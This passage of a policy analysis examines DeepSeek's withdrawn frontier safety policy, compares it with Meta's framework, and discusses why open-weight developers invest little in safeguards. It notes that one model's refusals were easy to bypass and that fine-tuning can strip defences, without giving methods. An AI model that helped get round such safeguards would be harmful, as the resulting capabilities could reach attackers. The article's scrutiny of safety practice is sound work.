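Judging by Concordia AI's results, the August version of V4 Pro would probably have been in L1 in every area, even though its refusals were fairly easy to get past. The tiers are based mainly on ability, so a model with weak safeguards could qualify for the lightest review.

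Because the policy compares a model with other models, a reckless release by one company can also relax the rules for another. In the earlier example, once someone has published a model that scores 80 on the hacking test, DeepSeek could treat one that scores 75 as L1 and publish it without a red-line analysis. The usual safety assessment might still stop the release, but the policy's strictest checks wouldn't apply.

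### The missing document

On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that DeepSeek had removed the policy from its website. The news site worked from copies that social media users had saved and gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews published a long account of the policy on 5 December without mentioning the removal.

DeepSeek may have removed the policy to correct the text, because it had published the document too early, or because it had changed its mind. Until the company restores or replaces the policy, outsiders cannot be sure that it applies. 刘 had already questioned whether AI companies would keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicted with commercial interests.

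### A comparison with Meta

Meta approached the same decision differently in the first version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025. Under that framework, Meta starts with catastrophic scenarios involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out. If the model wouldn't help significantly, Meta can release it. If it would, Meta rates the risk as high and doesn't release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario and Meta can't prevent this, Meta rates the risk as critical and stops development.

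DeepSeek first compares a model with its rivals and considers absolute limits only from L2 upwards. Meta's approach requires considering the harm even if better models exist, which is an advantage when those models are dangerous. But because Meta uses the word "uniquely", its assessment still depends partly on other models, since a model can't uniquely enable something that another public model already makes possible.

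DeepSeek also covers manipulation and loss of control, and its separate approval for weights suits open release better. Meta's 2025 rules are stricter at the highest risk levels. They don't allow the release of a high-risk model, while DeepSeek could publish a model as capable as any in the world if its own analysis showed enough margin. Each company decides which category its own models belong in.

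### Why developers invest so little, and report less

Casper and colleagues see few incentives for companies to develop strong safeguards for open models. A company pays for the research and computing, and may end up with a less capable model. Most of the benefit goes to potential victims, few of whom are customers. Academic researchers also have reason to hesitate, because even a successful defence will resist only a limited amount of tampering.

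Competition makes this worse because some dangerous abilities also attract users. DeepSeek advertised V4.1-Flash's cybersecurity results as the best among open models. Under the policy it published three months later, the same results would lead to more analysis and possibly a delay. Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce their models' hacking ability, which could put them behind on such tests unless their rivals do the same.

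DeepSeek's tiers could also encourage companies to wait for one another. If two developers have about equally capable models that would both count as L2, the first to publish has to complete the extra steps. The second developer's model may then be slightly weaker than the best one available, and therefore L1. The second developer could then skip those steps, but the first would already have released the risky ability.

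Developers have other reasons not to report tests they have already done. A company that reports how easily it removed its model's refusals invites bad press and may help an attacker choose a method. It can also look worse than a competitor that never ran the test, if regulators or customers compare companies by the problems they report.

Rewarding companies for how much they write could encourage the "safety washing" that Casper and colleagues warn against, in which a company presents itself as safer than it is. In their survey, a developer could move from "no mention" to "paragraph" by describing a defence that fails after a few dozen training steps. Reports would be more useful if they included the attack a developer tried, how much training it took and the result.

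Commercial interests can support safety. A business that builds a customer-service chatbot wants it to behave properly, which helps to explain why companies publish guard models. Business customers may also want evidence about the model itself. ChinaTechNews points out that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may still need to run their own safety tests before using DeepSeek's weights in high-risk applications. A good published evaluation could save many customers from repeating the same tests.

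Developers who want to keep publishing weights have another reason to invest in safeguards. A serious incident involving one open model could lead governments to restrict all of them, and Casper and colleagues suggest that better safeguards would help avoid such a backlash. But every open developer would benefit whether or not it had contributed, so each may leave the others to pay.

The Irish research group AIAL grades developers' public summaries of their training data on criteria such as clarity, completeness and usefulness. It assessed Thinking Machines' summary four days after the company last updated it (*Inkling*, 2026). Quick public grading gives a developer some reason to answer questions about its data, though graders can assess only what the developer chooses or has to disclose.

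Outsiders can also test the weights of open models directly, but some fear legal trouble if they do. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and some use legal terms or technical obstacles to prevent such testing. Promising not to sue these researchers would cost a developer very little compared with a new training run. It would also encourage independent tests, whose results the developer couldn't withhold by omitting them from its model card.
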